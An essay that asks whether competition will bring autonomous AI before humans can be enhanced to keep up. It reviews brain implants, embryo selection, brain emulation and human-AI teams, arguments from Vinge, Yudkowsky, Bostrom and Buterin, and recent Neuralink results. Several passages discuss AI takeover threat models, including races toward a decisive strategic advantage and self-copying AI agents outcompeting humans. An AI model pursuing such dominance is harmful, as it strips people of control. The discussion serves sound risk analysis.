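# Would competition lead someone to build autonomous AI before humans can be enhanced to keep up?

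## What does the claim say, and what would a human-integration path be?

The claim is that people will build autonomous AI that matches or exceeds human experts before anyone learns how to enhance humans to keep up with it. On this view, even companies and states that would prefer to wait for human enhancement will build the AI first, because they expect their rivals not to wait.

The claim responds to the hope that people can stay in charge of increasingly capable machines by becoming more capable themselves. In *Phase Lock*, a manifesto for linking brains to computers, Saturnin Pugnet (2026) describes this hope in terms of bandwidth, since machines improve quickly while people still steer them through keyboards, screens and clicks. He contrasts "alignment-by-control", which constrains a machine from outside, with "alignment-by-integration", which couples human values and intentions to the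 machine directly, and he expects control to work for only a few years. Pugnet is an advocate, so his text is not a neutral guide to what implants can do, but even he thinks the window for integration is brief and will close permanently once AI is too powerful to steer. If autonomous AI arrives before the implants are ready, integration will come too late to keep people in charge, even if the idea was good.

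A human-integration path is any step-by-step route to greater-than-human capability in which people enhance themselves or remain a working part of the system. Autonomous AI plans and carries out long tasks without a person directing each step.

### Four versions of the path

A brain-computer interface (BCI) links the brain to a computer by reading signals from the brain or writing signals to it. Ashlee Vance, in *The Merge*, a story for LIFE magazine, describes Noland Arbaugh, who was paralysed from the neck down in an accident in 2016. On January 28, 2024, he became the first person to receive an implant from Neuralink, a company Elon Musk founded. A surgeon removed a circular piece of his skull, and a robot sewed threads carrying electrodes into his motor cortex, the part of the brain that directs movement. Arbaugh moves a cursor by thinking about where he wants it to go. Before the implant,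 he tapped at a screen with a stick held in his mouth.

This is wonderful for Arbaugh, and it gives him roughly what other people get from a mouse. *Superintelligence Superintimate* (2026), a paper on AI-driven neural interfaces, finds the case for them strongest where doctors supervise the device, as in restoring speech or control of one's surroundings. To keep up with AI through integration, healthy people would need an implant that takes them well beyond what they can do now. *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, a page on the companion site for *If Anyone Builds It*, a book that calls for a halt to AI research, explains why that would be hard. Screens already deliver information to the brain, and the visual cortex is good at taking in words. To beat reading, an implant would have to connect in just the right way with a person's thoughts, beliefs and existing skills, and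 scientists are still far from knowing how the brain stores those.

Biological enhancement changes the brain itself. The mildest form is drugs such as modafinil, which doctors prescribe for narcolepsy and some healthy people take to stay alert. Embryo selection goes further. Suppose a couple has ten embryos from fertility treatment. A clinic reads each embryo's DNA and adds up many small genetic differences that correlate with test scores, and the couple chooses the embryo with the highest total. The gain is limited because they are choosing among children they could have had anyway, and the child then needs about twenty years to grow up. Gene editing, which rewrites the DNA directly, could in principle remove that limit, but the child would take just as long to grow up. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) accordingly refers to "the next several decades" when it raises the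 possibility of engineering people far more intelligent than anyone alive. *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids* (2025) regards external add-ons as inherently limited in a contest with AI and makes a more exotic proposal, which is to use brain organoids, small pieces of brain tissue grown in the laboratory.

Whole brain emulation means scanning a brain in enough detail to run a working copy of it on a computer. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who directed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, describes the procedure in The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*: freeze or vitrify a brain, cut it into thin slices, image the slices with microscopes, use software to trace the connections, combine the resulting map with models of how each type of neuron behaves, and run the result on a large enough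 computer.

The copy has to work for the same reasons as the original. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a language model trained on a person's diary. The model can imitate the writer's style, but if a reader asks about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely make one up. An emulation would find the memory or report that there is none. The fruit fly is the concrete example so far. Researchers have several complete wiring diagrams of adult fly brains, their whole-brain models reproduce known circuit activity, and one graphics processor can simulate an insect-sized nervous system.

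Emulation is an odd member of this family because the result is a program that needs no living brain once it runs. It belongs here because its supporters see it as the most advanced form of human enhancement. In *Uploading Brain into Computer*, Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018) call a complete merger of brains and computers the final goal of augmenting intelligence. Whether the person survives the procedure in any useful sense depends on how well it is done. Bostrom expects a crude emulation with a distorted, roughly human mind to come before a faithful one, and he expects the research to contribute to brain-inspired AI even earlier. Partial progress on emulation could therefore speed up the autonomous AI it competes with.

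Human-AI teams need no surgery. For example, a radiologist might examine a scan on which software has marked suspicious areas, sometimes overrule the software, and sign the diagnosis. The software augments her by increasing what she can do, whereas automation would do the task without her. The difference can be hard to see from outside, because a radiologist who approves every mark without looking keeps her title and salary but no longer contributes to the diagnosis. *AI as IA* (2025), a study of AI as an aid to human intellect, predicts that the spread of narrow superhuman systems will strengthen the case for a real fusion of people and machines, but that technical obstacles will leave us with ordinary tools like the radiologist's for some time.

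Writers on "the merge" often use the word more loosely than this. In *The Merge*, a 2017 blog post with the same title as Vance's story, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the merge had already begun with phones, search engines and social media feeds, and might take the form of electrodes or a close friendship with a chatbot. He called it probably our best-case scenario. In 2025 he was still describing a gradual process in which "the merge happens slowly" (quoted in TechRadar's *We are past the event horizon*), and in May 2026 he said OpenAI wants to build tools to "augment and elevate people" (reported in The Nation, 2026). Strad, a recent graduate who finds some comfort in the idea, argues that a person with a laptop and a language model already differs noticeably from a person without them. That is true, but if a phone counts as integration, then integration came first long ago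 and there is nothing left to dispute. The claim is only interesting for forms of integration that would bring people to the level of the machines they hope to keep up with.

### The argument in steps

1. Integration takes longer than autonomous AI.
2. Arriving first brings a large advantage, or is believed to.
3. No actor can hold back all the others.
4. So someone builds autonomous AI first.

The rest of the argument depends on AI being faster to develop than human enhancement. *If Anyone Builds It* argues by analogy that a cyborg horse able to keep pace with a racing car is possible in principle, but nobody would build one before the racing car, or at around the same time, even with a head start of two to twenty years. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* ranks the paths similarly. According to the summary in *A Visualization of Nick Bostrom’s Superintelligence*, he thinks brain-computer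 interfaces are unlikely to produce superintelligence, meaning an intellect that greatly exceeds the best humans in almost every field, but that biological enhancement could produce a weak form of it.

A technology can take longer because it is harder or because fewer people work on it. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a 2008 roadmap that gave emulation about a 50 percent chance of being achieved by 2064. It also notes that emulation has its own bottlenecks, such as scanning, so progress in AI would not necessarily speed it up to the same degree. Some of the gap between the routes may be due to neglect, in which case more money could narrow it.

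The step about advantage describes a race, a contest in which each side gains by finishing before its rivals and so has a reason to speed up. For example, if two newspapers have the same scoop, the first to print it gets the readers, so each editor is tempted to skip the last phone call to check the facts. The strength of that temptation depends on the winner's advantage, meaning how much better off the first to finish is than the others.

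For most technologies that advantage has been small or brief. Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* points out that Edison got rich from electricity, Benz and Ford from cars, and Jobs and Gates from computers, but every developed country now has all three. Nuclear weapons were different, because a country either had them or did not, and a short lead helped to decide a war. The essay treats AI as an ordinary technology unless a system can improve itself so fast that a lead of months becomes impossible to close. Gwern, in *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, asks those who want to race what use it is to reach human-level AI a year or two early if they then stand by while their rival catches up. A column from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, criticizes the word "race" because it suggests a finish line with a winner and a loser.

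These are good objections to the idea that the prize is real, but they weaken the argument less, because it only requires people to believe in the prize. *Counter considerations on AI arms races*, a critique of racing, attributes the race to the promise of a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead so large that it would guarantee complete domination of the world. A government that believes such a lead is possible will race for it whether or not it is. An episode of the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2025) says that the more important you think AI will be, the more it matters to you who gets it first. It then argues that safety measures are too small a burden to decide the race.

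Fear of the technology slows AI developers less than it should, because harm from one developer's AI falls on everyone and the developer bears only part of it. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, describe how competing AI teams can each reduce their precautions a little in response to the others, until all of them are running a danger that none would have chosen. But a winner who inherits a ruined world has won nothing, so *Superintelligence 28*, a reading-group post on Bostrom's book, argues that a race usually leads to too little safety rather than none. The same post reports a doubt from the policy researcher Miles Brundage, who points out that care and speed need not conflict. If AI developers came to concentrate on systems that complement people and learn from long contact with them, safer systems might also be more capable. That would favour human-AI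 teams in particular.

A company can stop only its own project, and a government can stop only the companies on its soil. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* argues that real limits would take an unprecedented degree of state surveillance and coercion, and puts its hope in merging people with machines faster. Altman wrote in 2017 that the process "probably cannot be stopped", though he also wanted worldwide coordination and complained that it was slow to come. *If Anyone Builds It* fully accepts that integration is slower, but concludes that humanity should halt AI research. The difficulty of stopping development depends heavily on how many actors are able to build autonomous AI, since five would be easier to hold back than five thousand.

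### What counts as first

A technology can come first in a laboratory demonstration, on the market, or in performance, and the gaps between these can be long. Astral Codex Ten notes that many steps separated the first halting prototype of the car from its widespread adoption. Demonstrations do little to settle whether integration or autonomous AI comes first, since Arbaugh's brain-controlled cursor counts as a demonstration of integration and any program that finishes an errand unaided counts as one of autonomous AI. Sales don't settle much either, because companies already sell AI both to help people with their work and to do it in their place.

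"First" therefore means first to exceed human experts across a broad range of their work. Bostrom cites a survey of AI researchers that used a lower standard, which required a machine to do most human professions only as well as a typical person. An enhanced human meets the stricter standard by outperforming today's best unenhanced experts because of the enhancement. A team of a person and software must also do better than the software would alone. Otherwise, it counts as autonomous AI.

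### Two readings, and what would tell them apart

People who make this argument often conflate two explanations of why AI would come before human enhancement. On the ease reading, AI comes first because it is easier to build. A single laboratory with no competitors, free to work on both routes, would still finish the AI first. The reasons in If Anyone Builds It are all of this kind, and none involves a rival company or state. Bostrom gives the same kind of reason when he writes that the ultimate limits of information processing in machines far exceed those of any biological brain, however enhanced.

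On the rivalry reading, autonomous AI comes first because rivals will not wait for human enhancement, even if they would all prefer that slower route. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) fits this reading. It argues that intense economic or international competition would weaken human influence over AI, and describes pressure to remove humans from the whole process. That pressure would be strongest on human-AI teams, where the person is usually slower than the AI.

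The rivalry reading depends on autonomous AI being a faster route to superhuman ability than implants. If implants were faster, rivals would race to build those instead. The ease reading doesn't require rivalry, but it explains less than it seems to, because a lone developer who feared AI could choose not to build it, even though it is easier.

The ease reading would be supported if AI passed experts in one field after another while implants and gene editing still only restored abilities lost to illness or injury, especially if human enhancement had been well funded. It would be weakened if a well-funded integration programme closed the gap quickly, or if experts working with AI outperformed the same AI alone year after year.

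The rivalry reading would be better supported if developers sped up or dropped precautions when a competitor pulled ahead, and eased off when the competitor fell behind. It would be less well supported if a developer with a secure lead kept going just as fast, or if rivals kept an agreement to hold back even when they could gain by breaking it. Developers' statements about their motives are weaker evidence than their behavior, because a company that wants to build autonomous AI anyway has good reason to blame its competitors.

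The remedies also differ. If AI comes first because of rivalry, an agreement that each side trusts the others to keep might be enough to change the order, since all of them would rather go slowly. If AI comes first because it is easier to build, reducing the rivalry would not change the order, and only a deliberate halt to AI or a very large acceleration of the human route would reverse it.

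## Why did some writers expect machines to come first, and others expect humans to keep up?

The best-known case for machines coming first is almost entirely that AI would be easier to build than enhanced humans, with competition playing only a small part. Vernor Vinge, writing earlier, gave competition a much larger part but thought that enhancing people was probably easier. The arguments from difficulty and from competition are therefore both decades old, but they were not originally combined.

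### A partnership with an end date

*Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) is the classic statement of the hope that people could keep up by working closely with computers. Licklider, an American psychologist who later directed computing research at the Pentagon, began by tracking his own working hours. He found that about 85 percent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. Once he spent several hours converting the results of six experiments into a comparable form, then needed only a few seconds to see what they meant. He wanted a computer to do the preparation and leave the interpretation to him.

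The plan relied on people and computers being good at different things. People take in information slowly and make mistakes, but their brains run many processes at once and they can change course when something unexpected happens. The computers of 1960 were fast and exact, but they did only one or a few operations at a time and followed a program fixed in advance. Licklider therefore left goals, hypotheses and judgment to people and gave calculation and clerical work to the machine. He expected the machine to contribute clearly less than people to recognizing patterns. He also described how a partnership can go wrong. In some large control systems, engineers had tried to automate everything, and the remaining operators were there to help the machine by doing whatever had proved infeasible to automate.

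He did not expect the partnership to last forever, and conceded that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future. He cited an Air Force study group that put the first militarily significant machine thinking at around 1980. That left five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, though he added that the fifteen might be 10 or 500. He did not factor rivalry into this forecast. So even in the founding text on the human side, he only claimed that the time before machines dominate would be long and unusually creative. Its length depends on the differences between people and computers, and those have shrunk. For example, he gave the computer a minor role in pattern recognition, which is now one of the things neural networks do best.

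In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, told a NASA symposium that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He thought it might come from AI or from what he called intelligence amplification, and that amplification was very likely much easier because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in building a mind. He argued that building up from people ought to be easier than first working out what people are and then making machines that are all of that. A person with a doctorate and a good workstation, he wrote, could probably already get top marks on any written intelligence test.

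Yet he also thought that no law could stop AI. Every advance in automation, he argued, gives such a large economic, military or even artistic advantage that a country that bans it only ensures that someone else gets it first. He expected competition to favour unrestricted machines over safe ones too, because rules strict enough to make a machine safe would make it less capable.

These two claims are in tension, because if amplification is the easier route to superhuman ability, rivals should take it. Vinge does not address this, but the claims could be reconciled. Automation could be harder but more profitable, because an amplified worker still needs a salary and sleep. Vinge did expect automation to take over higher and higher levels of work, leaving the productive part to a shrinking elite. The two routes might also succeed at about the same time, since he thought progress in each would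 help the other. Much of what he counted as amplification was quite ordinary, such as better networks and chess tournaments open to human-computer teams. He thought the Internet might lead to superhuman ability before anything else did.

If he is right about competition, nobody can stop others from pursuing a route. Showing which route is quicker takes a separate argument about how difficult each one is.

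He had also hoped that amplification would prove safer, but he ended up unsure. One reader of his draft pointed out that amplification would create a sinister elite. Millions of years of evolution have also made humans competitive, which a machine designed from scratch might not be.

### Why upgrading a brain looked harder than building a mind

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work full-time on the dangers of AI, made the argument about difficulty in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008) and reached the opposite conclusion from Vinge. He considered a deliberately extreme plan in which, before anyone builds an AI, we scan individual people into computers neuron by neuron, upgrade them slowly until they are extremely intelligent, and let them deal with the problem. He asked whether this was possible before asking whether it was desirable, to avoid getting attached to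 an option that was never available.

His first objection is that computers should be powerful enough for AI well before they are powerful enough for emulation. An emulation has to reproduce every accident of biology that affects how the brain processes information, which takes far more computing power than the brain itself has. Someone who designs an AI from scratch can leave those accidents out.

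The next argument concerns brain science. Before researchers could scan a whole brain in enough detail to copy a person, their instruments would have been giving them excellent pictures of working neural circuits for years. Even then, the scan would only produce a copy of the person. To make the copy smarter, researchers would have to understand how the brain's high-level functions produce intelligence, and by then they would probably know more than they need to build an AI.

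The brain is also risky to modify. Its parts evolved to work together within narrow limits, with no provision for later changes. Yudkowsky points out that a shift in the balance of neurotransmitters can be enough to trigger schizophrenia. An upgraded person might therefore be brilliant and insane, and the risk grows as the upgrade goes further beyond the brain's original design. Milder measures avoid this problem but achieve too little. Caffeine may make some people a bit sharper, but it does not make anyone smarter than Einstein. If enhancement only produces another very clever person, it would be cheaper to find an existing one.

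He also worried about delay. Regulators might refuse to approve experiments on people, and even geniuses take years to learn their field.

Finally, he was unwilling to adopt a plan that fails catastrophically if enhancement is late. Suppose the people who could work on safe AI wait for enhanced humans to do it better. If enhancement turns out to be harder than AI, someone else builds an AI while nobody knows how to make it safe, and the wait could be fatal. If AI turns out to be far harder, they would have lost nothing by working on it in the meantime. Waiting helps only in a small range of cases in between.

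Only this last step of the argument depends on other people. He thought waiting was dangerous because somebody else might not wait, and that giving up a technology altogether tends to require unanimity, which he considered impossible to get. The rest of the argument is about ease rather than competition, since nobody in it speeds up because a rival has.

Yudkowsky was also less certain than his reputation suggests. He wrote that he was not strongly confident that AI was easier or safer than augmentation, and he did not claim in the chapter that machines must come first. He thought there might be an enhancement technique that was easier, safer and powerful enough to matter, and said that if so he might switch jobs.

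The gap in the argument is that an emulation could outperform people without any upgrade, if someone ran it a hundred times faster or made a thousand copies. Vinge called a human-level mind running at high speed "weak superhumanity", and it requires no understanding of how intelligence works. The upgrading step would then be unnecessary, but the computing power needed would be an even bigger obstacle.

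The chapter's assumption that AI needs deep understanding also looks wrong now, but this strengthens its conclusion. Developers made modern language models more capable largely by training bigger networks on more data, without a theory of intelligence, but upgrading a living brain still seems to require deep scientific understanding.

### The bird and the horse

The chapter's most famous passage compares a bird with a Boeing 747. Yudkowsky argues that building a 747 from scratch is hard, but scaling up an existing bird to the size of a 747 is harder. It would be easier to build the plane first and then, figuratively, have the plane upgrade the bird. The bird can already fly, but you cannot scale up that ability until you understand flight, and by then you can build a plane.

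Some arithmetic shows why he is right about birds. A large albatross has a wingspan of about 3 metres, and a 747 has one of about 60. An albatross enlarged twenty times in every direction would have 400 times the wing area (20 × 20) but 8,000 times the weight (20 × 20 × 20), so each square metre of wing would carry twenty times the load. The bird would need new bones, new muscles and a new way of getting energy, and hardly any of the original bird would still be useful.

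Copying a bird exactly is also harder than it sounds. Heninger (2023), writing for the research group AI Impacts, notes that an emulation of a whole bird would have to describe the quantum state of a pair of electrons to reproduce the way birds navigate. Other parts of the bird would need far less detail, but aircraft designers could ignore all of this. The comparison is limited, though, because the dispute over AI is about a broad range of expert work, and a machine can beat an animal at one measurable task long before it matches everything the animal can do. A 747 is better than a bird at carrying a heavy load quickly, but Heninger points out that birds also sing and drop nuts in front of cars, which a 747 can't do.

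*If Anyone Builds It*, which Yudkowsky wrote with Nate Soares in 2025, describes a cyborg horse built with the technology of 1908 that competes with the Model T, Ford's first mass-market car. The horse loses even with a head start, because anyone who can build a motor and mechanical legs good enough for a racing horse already has most of what they need for a car, and the car doesn't have to keep a horse alive.

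But in both comparisons, the target is far beyond what the animal can do, so stretching the animal is the wrong way to reach it. People disagree about whether the human brain is in that position. Some evidence suggests it isn't, including Yudkowsky's own remark elsewhere in the 2008 chapter that chimpanzees are only a hairbreadth from us in evolutionary terms, yet we ended up with all the technology. Fairly small changes to a primate brain once produced an enormous gain. Another such change might too, although natural selection had millions of years to find the last one and did not have to operate on a living adult.

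According to *SRG 4*, a reading-group summary of a chapter of Bostrom's 2014 book, he also believes that genetic technologies might produce a population whose average member is smarter than anyone who has ever lived. One method is iterated embryo selection, which packs many rounds of selection into a single generation. Another is "spell-checking", which removes the small mutations that everyone's DNA carries. Neither method requires building AI first.

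Starting from scratch is not always easier than modifying something that already exists. Drug companies make insulin with genetically modified microbes because living cells can already do the difficult chemistry. Vinge favoured amplification for the same reason, that it is easier to build on existing abilities, and for insulin this proved correct. Aircraft and cars are two cases where starting from scratch was easier, so an argument that uses only them leaves out cases like insulin.

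Even so, selected children have to grow up, and a brain has to fit inside a skull, while a developer can keep adding computers. The analogies are convincing as arguments that people could not keep pace indefinitely with machines that keep improving, but much weaker as arguments that enhanced people could not outperform today's best experts.

### What an implant could add

Genetic enhancement is too slow to help anyone now alive, which is one reason people who hope to keep up talk mostly about implants. According to *SRG 4*, Bostrom doubts that implants will lead to superintelligence, partly because they carry substantial health risks. A paralysed patient may sensibly accept brain surgery that a healthy person would refuse. He also thinks that the existing ways of getting information into and out of the brain are hard to beat, and that the brain has other bottlenecks. A faster connection would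 not help someone who already reads faster than they can absorb the material.

In 1993, Vinge gave rough data rates for connecting brains to computers. A link of 100 bits per second would greatly help a stroke patient. A connection to the optic nerve might carry about a million bits per second, but surgeons would have to place a huge web of electrodes with extreme precision, and the patient would give up an existing channel. Adding a new channel to the existing senses would be far harder. He wondered whether this might work if the connection were present while the brain was forming, and suggested experiments on animal embryos.

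Yudkowsky and Soares add that even a successful implant might not be enough for humans to keep up. In *If Anyone Builds It*, they imagine a person who can download experiences and control ten computers by thought, and point out that an AI could do the same ten thousand times faster with a million computers. They still favour human augmentation, because smarter people might find a way out.

### The case for keeping up

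In *My techno-optimism*, Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the blockchain network Ethereum, argues for integrating humans with AI by ruling out the alternatives (Buterin, 2023). One alternative is to give a single international body control of superintelligence, but he doubts that people would trust it. He ran nine small Twitter polls asking whether people would rather have a single group monopolize advanced AI or have everyone's AI delayed by ten years. He varied the group he named, and the majority chose delay in all nine polls.

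Another option is to have many AIs that balance each other. Buterin's experience with Ethereum makes him doubt that such a balance would last. The share of the network running on its most popular software fell from over 70 percent to under 45 percent, but only because people worked at it. Among AIs that can improve themselves, the strongest might pull ahead too quickly for anyone to restore the balance. Even if the balance held, he thinks humans would end up as pets.

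For Buterin, the remaining option is to merge humans with AI. He starts with ordinary tools, such as image editors in which an artist and an AI improve a picture together. He thinks these will not be enough, because someone will eventually build an AI that thinks a thousand times faster than we do, and people using tools by hand could not compete with it. So he proposes brain-computer interfaces as a first step, which would cut the delay between person and machine from seconds to milliseconds. Biological enhancement and perhaps uploading would follow. Buterin thinks this is the most natural route to a future that is both superintelligent and human. He argues that it may also be safer, since a person who gives feedback at every step has less reason to hand high-level planning over to the AI. It would also give developers something to build, whereas much of the AI safety movement only tells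 them to stop.

Buterin accepts part of the machines-first argument. He agrees that someone will build superintelligence unless a world government prevents it, and that unenhanced people would lose to it. But he rejects the premise that integration has to take longer. In his view, developers can change the order by being selective about what they speed up. In an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, he said that we have to accelerate humans and make ourselves stronger. He was wary of a pause in AI development because the global system needed to enforce it could later block human enhancement too.

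Wanting the order to change does not make interfaces arrive sooner. In the same interview, Buterin repeated a common criticism of his wider programme: it's fine if you expect AI in fifty years, but what if it comes in five? The criticism is especially strong for interfaces that require brain surgery on healthy people. Faster communication with the computer also solves only part of the problem. Suppose someone takes ten seconds to make a decision and two seconds to type it. A perfect interface cuts the total from twelve seconds to ten, while an AI that thinks a thousand times faster makes the same decision in a hundredth of a second.

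Beren Millidge, a machine learning researcher, responded to the technical objections in a 2023 essay that he labelled speculative. He argued that brains and artificial neural networks represent the world in similar ways. A network stores a word or an image as a long list of numbers called an embedding, and similar things get similar lists. If the brain does something comparable, a fairly simple formula might be enough to translate between the two, with each number on one side calculated as a weighted sum of the numbers on the other. Researchers could estimate the weights by showing the same pictures to a person and a network. Yudkowsky and Soares think science is far from decoding the format in which the brain stores thoughts, but Millidge thinks it is close to one that engineers already use. He sees the bottleneck as how much data a device can read from the brain and write to it.

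This is the most direct challenge to the claim that integration is technically harder, and it can be partly tested. But identifying which picture someone is looking at from their brain activity is much easier than writing a new skill into their brain. More bandwidth also probably means more electrodes, which raises Bostrom's worry about health again.

Millidge also rejects the idea that the first AI to pull ahead takes everything. He expected cost to limit the growth of models, letting many companies catch up and AI spread gradually, as electricity did. Gradual progress would give people time to develop interfaces, but he didn't think it would make people safe. Large numbers of AI agents would compete, copy themselves and evolve, and humans, who reproduce slowly and use more energy, would lose out. He therefore thought people have to merge with AI and, in the meantime, prevent large populations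 of independent agents from forming, but he didn't expect this to happen by default.

His own estimates make it hard to see how interfaces would arrive in time. He thought working interfaces were feasible within a few decades, but that turning a language model into an agent was cheap and fairly straightforward, since it takes little more than a program that repeatedly prompts the model for the next step and carries it out. If he was right on both points, people would have to hold off on building agents for decades while they waited for interfaces, which are harder to build.

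## How fast is each route moving?

Autonomous AI is moving fastest by a wide margin. In early 2026 the best system could finish about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person two working days. The best brain implants let paralysed people use a computer about as quickly as a healthy person with a mouse. Embryo selection offers a few IQ points to children who will start work in the late 2040s. Nobody has mapped the complete brain of any mammal. In 2023 Millidge guessed that brain interfaces would take decades and AI agents would not, and that guess has held up well so far.

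### How an implant reads a command

When a neuron fires, it gives off a brief electrical pulse that a nearby electrode can detect. Neurons in the motor cortex fire at different rates depending on which movement a person attempts, even after an injury has cut the brain off from the muscles.

In a simplified case with two electrodes, the first picks up 40 pulses a second when a paralysed man tries to move his hand right and 10 when he tries to move it left. The second does the same for up and down. A program called a decoder learns these patterns by recording his brain activity while he tries to follow targets at known positions. After that, if the first electrode picks up 40 pulses a second and the second picks up 25, halfway between its two extremes, the decoder moves the cursor straight right. Neuralink's implant has about 1,000 electrodes and the signals are noisy, so the real calculation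 is statistical, but the principle is the same. According to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), a French digest of the company's announcements, participants begin by trying to move a hand and after a few minutes stop thinking about the hand.

To decode speech, surgeons place the electrodes over the part of the motor cortex that controls the mouth and throat. The decoder typically estimates which sounds the person is trying to make, and a language model then picks the words that best fit those sounds. Some of the accuracy therefore comes from the language model's training on English rather than from the brain signal.

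The usual score for cursor control is bits per second. In the test, a grid of squares appears on the screen, one square lights up, and the person clicks on it as quickly as possible. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. It takes ten such questions to single out one square among 1,024, because 2 multiplied by itself ten times is 1,024, so one correct click on that grid is worth about 10 bits. Researchers commonly calculate the score like this, where N is the number of squares:

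bits per second = log₂(N − 1) × (correct clicks − wrong clicks) ÷ seconds

Someone who makes one correct click a second and no mistakes on the 1,024-square grid scores about 10. A finer grid makes each click worth more, but its squares are smaller and harder to hit.

### What the implants can do so far

Arbaugh, Neuralink's first participant, controlled a cursor with his brain implant at 4.6 bits per second in his first research session. Neuralink's *PRIME Study Progress Update* (2024) calls that a world record for cursor control with a brain implant. He later reached 8.0 and was trying to beat the company's engineers, who scored about 10 with an ordinary mouse.

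In between, some of the threads slipped out of his brain. His daily best fell to about 2 and recovered only after the engineers rewrote the software to get more out of the remaining electrodes. Brains move and heal, a problem chip designers don't have. Neuralink has since changed its methods and says the signal improved in 18 of the next 20 participants, according to Tesla Mag.

By the end of January 2026 the company had 21 participants, up from the 12 it reported in September, according to Reuters. The company put the average for an able-bodied mouse user at 8 to 10 bits per second. Several participants had reached that range, and one, Nick, passed 10 in his first week. Some also typed at up to 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements. Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* describes another team's work, in which a person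 with a spinal cord injury typed 22 words a minute, with errors in 1.6 percent of words, by attempting finger movements on a standard keyboard layout.

Software is now a large part of the progress. The News International's *Neuralink brain implant trials reach 50,000 hours* describes how Neuralink trained its decoders on more than 50,000 hours of recordings from its participants, so that new sessions no longer start from scratch. In one experiment, engineers took a model trained on one participant, kept 99 percent of it fixed, and adapted the rest to another participant. The adapted model beat the decoder the second participant had been using. This suggests that people's brain signals have much in common, which supports Millidge's argument that engineers can learn to translate them. The company also claimed a new performance record, but the report gives no figure.

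Speech has improved most. On October 28, 2026, Neuralink announced that a participant with ALS, a disease that gradually destroys the nerves controlling the muscles, had produced 75 words a minute in the first week of use, with a vocabulary of 125,000 words and an error rate of 5.8 percent. Three years earlier, the first implant to handle a vocabulary of that size managed 62 words a minute but got 23.8 percent of them wrong. A BrainGate implant in 2024 cut the error rate to 9.8 percent but produced only about 32 words a minute, according to El Español's *La telepatía de Elon Musk coge forma* (2026). From the first of these implants to Neuralink's, the error rate fell by about three quarters and the speed rose by about a fifth.

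That comparison is rough, and the newest of the three figures is the weakest evidence. It comes from one person, and 凤凰网's *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (2026), a Chinese news report, points out that Neuralink has not published a peer-reviewed paper on it or explained what the participant had to do in the test or how stable the result is. The task matters because reading assigned sentences aloud is easier to decode than conversation. The trial will include about six people and is mainly meant to count harms from the device or the surgery over twelve months.

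There is better evidence that speech implants last. Casey Harrell, who has ALS, has used a BrainGate implant almost every day for nearly two years, and used it to write his share of an article, as he and Card explain there. Neuralink also has competition from Paradromics, an American company whose first implant recipient had her operation in June 2026. Paradromics announced that she has since chosen her own words, answered open questions and talked to her grandchildren on the phone.

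### Restoring a mouse is not exceeding a person

A healthy person would gain almost nothing from these implants. An engineer who scores 10 bits per second with a mouse would score about the same with an implant, and would need brain surgery to get it. People talk at about 160 words a minute, more than twice as fast as the record speech implant. Neuralink's target for speech, 140 words a minute, would only bring a patient close to that pace.

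On October 30, 2026, Elon Musk wrote that the output of Neuralink's implant would far exceed the fastest human speech or typing "in a few years". Tesla Mag notes that Neuralink has published no date or figure to support this. His earlier forecasts were far too optimistic. According to Clubic's *Elon Musk promet de rendre la vue aux aveugles*, he predicted in July 2024 that about a thousand people would have implants by 2026. About 21 people had them at the start of that year.

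The hardware could probably carry much more information than it does now. Neuralink plans to go from 1,000 electrodes to 3,000. *Information transfer rate exceeds 200 bits/second in a high-density intracortical brain-computer interface* (Perkins, Trumpis and colleagues, 2026), a poster from Paradromics, reports over 200 bits per second, against roughly 10 for electrodes on the surface of the brain and 1 for electrodes inside a blood vessel. The Paradromics figure comes from a preclinical test of how much information the device can transmit, while Neuralink's is the score of a person trying to hit squares, so the twentyfold difference doesn't mean Paradromics is that far ahead.

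A person may not be able to use all of the larger channel's capacity. Paradromics itself cites an estimate by Zheng and Meister that deliberate human activity, from typing to playing a video game, amounts to about 10 bits per second. The brain processes far more information than that, but most of it never becomes a choice. For example, the company estimates that coordinating the body's joints takes 465 bits per second. A larger channel could therefore make a robotic arm move much more naturally, but it would not help the person decide faster what to do with the arm.

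An implant might get round this by sending mental pictures directly. Someone who pictures a machine part may have much more detail in mind than they could describe in a minute, so sending the picture itself would be a real improvement on speech. But reading an imagined picture accurately enough for that is a different problem from moving a cursor, and none of the results above is relevant to it.

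These devices also read from the brain without writing to it. Neuralink hopes to write to it with Blindsight, which would send camera images to the visual cortex of blind people. Musk said in March 2025 that a person would receive one by the end of that year. According to Clubic, the company has so far tried it only in monkeys. IBTimes UK's *Musk Announces Neuralink With 3X Capability* reports that Musk has also said implants will dramatically augment people's intelligence "at some point", without giving a more specific date.

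### Approvals

On March 13, 2026, China became the first country to approve an implanted brain-computer interface for sale, according to Reuters' *China approves market launch of brain-computer interface medical device in world first* (2026). The device, called NEO, helps people with spinal cord injuries in the neck to grasp objects with a special glove. Patients must be between 18 and 60 and only partly paralysed, and the electrodes rest on the dura, the membrane around the brain (Isaacs-Thomas, *ICYMI*, 2026). Electrodes outside the brain tissue are safer to place but pick up less signal. The trial behind the approval covered 32 cases at about a dozen hospitals, according to Fudan University's *World’s First BCI for Hand Movement Approved in China* (2026).

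A regulator will approve an implant based on 32 cases if the device is fairly gentle and the patients badly need it. The regulator would presumably accept much less risk for a healthy customer.

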